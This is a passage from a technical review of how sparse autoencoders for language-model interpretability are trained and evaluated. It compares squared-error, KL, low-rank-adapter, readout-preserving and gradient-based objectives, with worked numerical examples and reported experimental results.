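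The correction need not make the reconstruction closer to the activation. With the codes held fixed, no linear change to a fully trained decoder can lower its squared error. Changing the decoder to reduce the KL therefore increases the squared error in directions where the model is less sensitive. For the earlier two-coordinate activation with F = diag(4, 0.01), an error of (0.1, 0) has a squared length of 0.01 and a KL of about 0.02. An error of (0.05, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.0425, more than four times as large, but a KL of only about 0.005.

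These results partly support training with squared error. If ordinary training had found mostly useless latents, such a small shared correction would be unlikely to help so much. Squared error may be a good way to do most of the training, with the behavioural loss needed only to adjust the result. But the correction leaves at least half of the gap in cross-entropy. It also depends only on the decoder's summed output, so its success doesn't show that individual latents match features. A dictionary of rotated latents would produce the same sum and could receive the same correction.

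### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) keep the SAE fixed and add low-rank adapters to the language model's attention and MLP layers. A weight matrix W becomes W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices. They train only A and B, minimising the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

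Adapting the model with 15 million tokens of training closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for Gemma Scope SAEs. Larger models improved more. Adapting the model was also much faster than training an SAE on KL from the start. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary TopK SAE with adapters reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 after about 12 hours, while the KL-trained SAE took 243 hours to reach the same value. For easier targets, the speedup was as small as threefold. On Llama-3.2-1B, the KL-trained SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model did. Chen and colleagues stopped training the KL-trained SAEs after more than a week, possibly before they had converged, and did not tune the learning rate for those SAEs.

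Adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave, on average, 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers, which again suggests that much of the damage has a simple cause. The effect varied a lot across tokens, however, and the loss got worse on 37% of them. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the adapted model was reaching its predictions by another route. They found no sign of this, as its activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original model's than they were without adapters.

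Adapters help most when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as they would like to do when tracing circuits. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters lowered the model's cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78. Chen and colleagues haven't tested whether the resulting circuits are more accurate.

Benchmark scores also improved, although the SAE's weights hadn't changed. When Chen and colleagues adapted every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including those before the SAE, accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, and the best SCR score rose from 0.448 to 0.526. Absorption and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The adapters changed the activations the SAE receives, so some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming easier to describe.

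The main objection to the method is that it changes the model, when a researcher usually wants to explain the original. Chen and colleagues reply that anyone who splices in an SAE is already studying a changed model, and that their adapters bring its predictions closer to the original's. This reply works for experiments that run the model on reconstructions, but not for someone who uses latents only to monitor the original model's activations, because the adapters don't improve the SAE itself.

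If the only aim is to reduce the damage from splicing in the SAE, changing the SAE seems to work at least as well as adapting the model. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

### Preserving linear readouts

Not every use of an SAE involves running the rest of the model. Researchers often fit a linear function, called a readout, that predicts some property of the text from an activation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* adds a loss that keeps such readouts working after reconstruction. (The "decoder" in the title means the readout.)

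The method uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Put n activations into the rows of a matrix X. For any list of target values y, one for each activation, the best readout's predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The same calculation for the reconstructions X̂ gives a second matrix, K_X̂, and the difference K_X − K_X̂ shows how the predictions change for every possible target at once.

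Squared error and sparsity don't determine this difference. In the earlier example with the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE halves the first and another halves the second, with the same error and L0. Suppose a readout with λ = 0.5 is fitted to a property that is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. On the original activations, it gives 0.5 for the first token because the penalty shrinks predictions. Refitted on the first SAE's reconstructions, it gives 0.2, and on the second's it gives 0.5, which matches the original. For a property that is 1 only for the second token, the results are reversed, so which SAE is better depends on the property.

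The new loss combines both kinds of error:

loss = α‖X − X̂‖² ÷ ‖X‖² + γ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² ÷ ‖K_X Y‖² + sparsity term

The columns of Y are random targets, so the method needs no labels. It also favors high-variance directions less than squared error does. If an SAE could keep only a fixed number of directions, leaving out one with total squared size s would add s to the squared error but (s/(s + nλ))², which never exceeds 1, to the readout error. With nλ = 1, a direction with s = 100 counts 100 times as much as one with s = 1 in squared error, but only about four times as much in readout error. The SAE would still keep the larger direction first, so random targets alone can't make it prefer a small but important direction, although targets chosen for a particular family of tasks can.

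The loss needs its squared-error term because a refitted readout can compensate for any rotation of the axes. If the SAE applied the same rotation to every reconstruction, the readout error would be zero, but the language model's later layers would receive the wrong values.

The main test used BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small, each trained on 100 million tokens. In three paired runs, the new loss lowered the readout error by 10.6% to 11.4%, slightly lowered squared error, and left L0 nearly unchanged. Each optimisation step on stored activations took 21.3% longer, a small increase compared with the time needed to run the later layers. The new loss was clearly better on about two-thirds of random targets, while plain squared error was better on about 9%.

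The improvement in linear readouts did not carry over reliably to other goals. Splicing the new SAEs into GPT-2 lowered the KL by 1% to 2.6% on ordinary text, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. On Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents became very slightly worse at detecting known concepts, though the experiment compared only one pair of SAEs. An SAE can therefore keep linear readouts accurate without helping the model on a particular task or concentrating concepts in a few latents, even though people might call all three preserving information.

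The results were better when the researcher chose what to protect. On synthetic data, targets drawn from a chosen family of weak features lowered the error on new tasks from that family by 25%, without making reconstruction worse. But the researcher has to know in advance which tasks matter, and an SAE is often supposed to help discover that.

### Using gradients instead of full passes

A cheaper approach than running the model separately for every SAE is to compute once, for each original activation x, the gradient g of the model's next-token loss. Anthropic's interpretability team proposed this in April 2024 as an open problem, with the loss

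loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ| + α Σ|zᵢ(dᵢ·g)| + β|(x − x̂)·g|

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The first two terms are the usual ones. The product zᵢ(dᵢ·g), called the latent's attribution, estimates how much the latent contributes to the model's loss, so the third term encourages only a few latents to have a large effect. The last term estimates how much the SAE error would change the loss. If g is (0, 0.5), an error of (100, 0) adds nothing to that term, while an error of (0, 1) adds 0.5β.

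The gradients don't depend on the SAE, so researchers could store them with the activations, shuffle both and reuse them for several SAEs. This would double the storage and require a backward pass for each text. One gradient per token also covers only one direction, so an error at right angles to it gets no extra penalty, even if the error would change the probabilities of other tokens.

The last term is nonetheless closely related to KL. If it were squared and averaged over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, instead of computed only for the token that actually came next, the result at one position would be exactly eᵀFe, which is twice the small-error approximation to KL. Anthropic's version is therefore roughly related to the behavioural loss, but uses only one sample. It also does not account for errors large enough to make the approximation fail.

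Anthropic tried the loss only briefly, on a one-layer transformer, and thought the latents looked "about equally good" compared with the usual ones, but did not consider the result conclusive.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that putting gradients into the loss tended to be unstable and expensive. They kept squared error as the loss and used gradients to choose the active latents. Their gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the highest values of

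zᵢ + β zᵢ|dᵢ·g|

Suppose only one latent may be active, β is 100, and the two candidates have values of 3 and 1. Ordinary TopK chooses the first. If |dᵢ·g| is 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second, their scores are 6 and 11, so the gradient SAE chooses the second. Latents that aren't chosen get no gradient, so training gradually builds a dictionary from directions that affect the model's loss.

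On GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE had a similar squared error to ordinary TopK SAEs, and splicing it in raised the model's loss slightly less. At an L0 of 32, 34% of its latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for SAEs trained end to end. The largest difference was in steering, where Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to an activation and measured the probability of the tokens that the direction favours. On average, latents from the gradient SAE raised this probability more than five times as much as those from TopK. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had about equal effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with no effect.

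These results call for caution. Chen and colleagues say that the steering test doesn't follow the best practices other researchers had set out. The selection rule also uses the gradient of the loss on the true next token, so the choice of latents can carry information about that token. If evaluation uses the same rule, this leak could account for part of the small improvement in the spliced model's loss.

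Martin-Linares and Ling also kept squared error in the loss and used attribution only between training runs, to decide which latents to reuse. They ranked each latent by the 99th percentile of |zᵢ(dᵢ·g)|, with dᵢ scaled to length 1, and kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total. The 99th percentile favours latents that repeatedly have a large effect, and a few extreme tokens distort it less than the maximum. The method improved results on some benchmarks, which suggests that gradients are useful for choosing among latents but is only weak evidence on whether a gradient-based loss would learn better ones.

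### Does a behavioural loss only replace one proxy with another?

Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before end-to-end training was introduced, the cross-entropy increase was a partly independent check on SAEs because training did not target it. For an SAE trained on KL, a small increase in cross-entropy mostly shows that training worked.

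They reply that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. KL and the cross-entropy increase measure this directly, so optimising them is better than optimising squared error and hoping that they improve.

The reply is convincing if the goal is behavioural fidelity, meaning a spliced model that makes nearly the same predictions as the original. KL measures this, at least on text like the training data. Squared error is a more indirect proxy, and training with it can waste latents, as happened with the 593.

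The case for a behavioural loss such as KL is much weaker when the goal is feature recovery. KL, like squared error, depends on the reconstruction and not on the latents that produced it. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the correct dictionary and the one with latents such as "red square" both have a KL of zero, and a sparsity penalty would favour the latter under either loss. A behavioural loss can stop an SAE from using latents for information that doesn't affect the model's output, but it doesn't test whether the remaining latents match the model's own features.

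KL also has a problem that squared error doesn't, because the spliced model may produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. Evidence from later-layer errors and random seeds suggests that this happens when KL is the only target. Adding squared error, at the same layer or at later ones, limits the problem. A behavioural loss therefore seems most useful when added to squared error, with separate tests to judge the latents.

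Some of the same researchers have since concluded that matching the output under ordinary conditions is too weak a test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into many simple parts. On each input, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output. Training searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and penalises the resulting change in output. An explanation that works only because supposedly unused parts happen to balance one another would fail this test, although it could pass an ordinary KL test.

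Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared it with several kinds of transcoder. They report that it held up better than end-to-end training when evaluation conditions differed from training conditions. This supports the worry that a low KL can be specific to how researchers measured it. The method still optimises a proxy, but one that is harder to satisfy by accident. So far they have shown it only on a small model. It also explains weights, so it isn't a direct replacement for an SAE.
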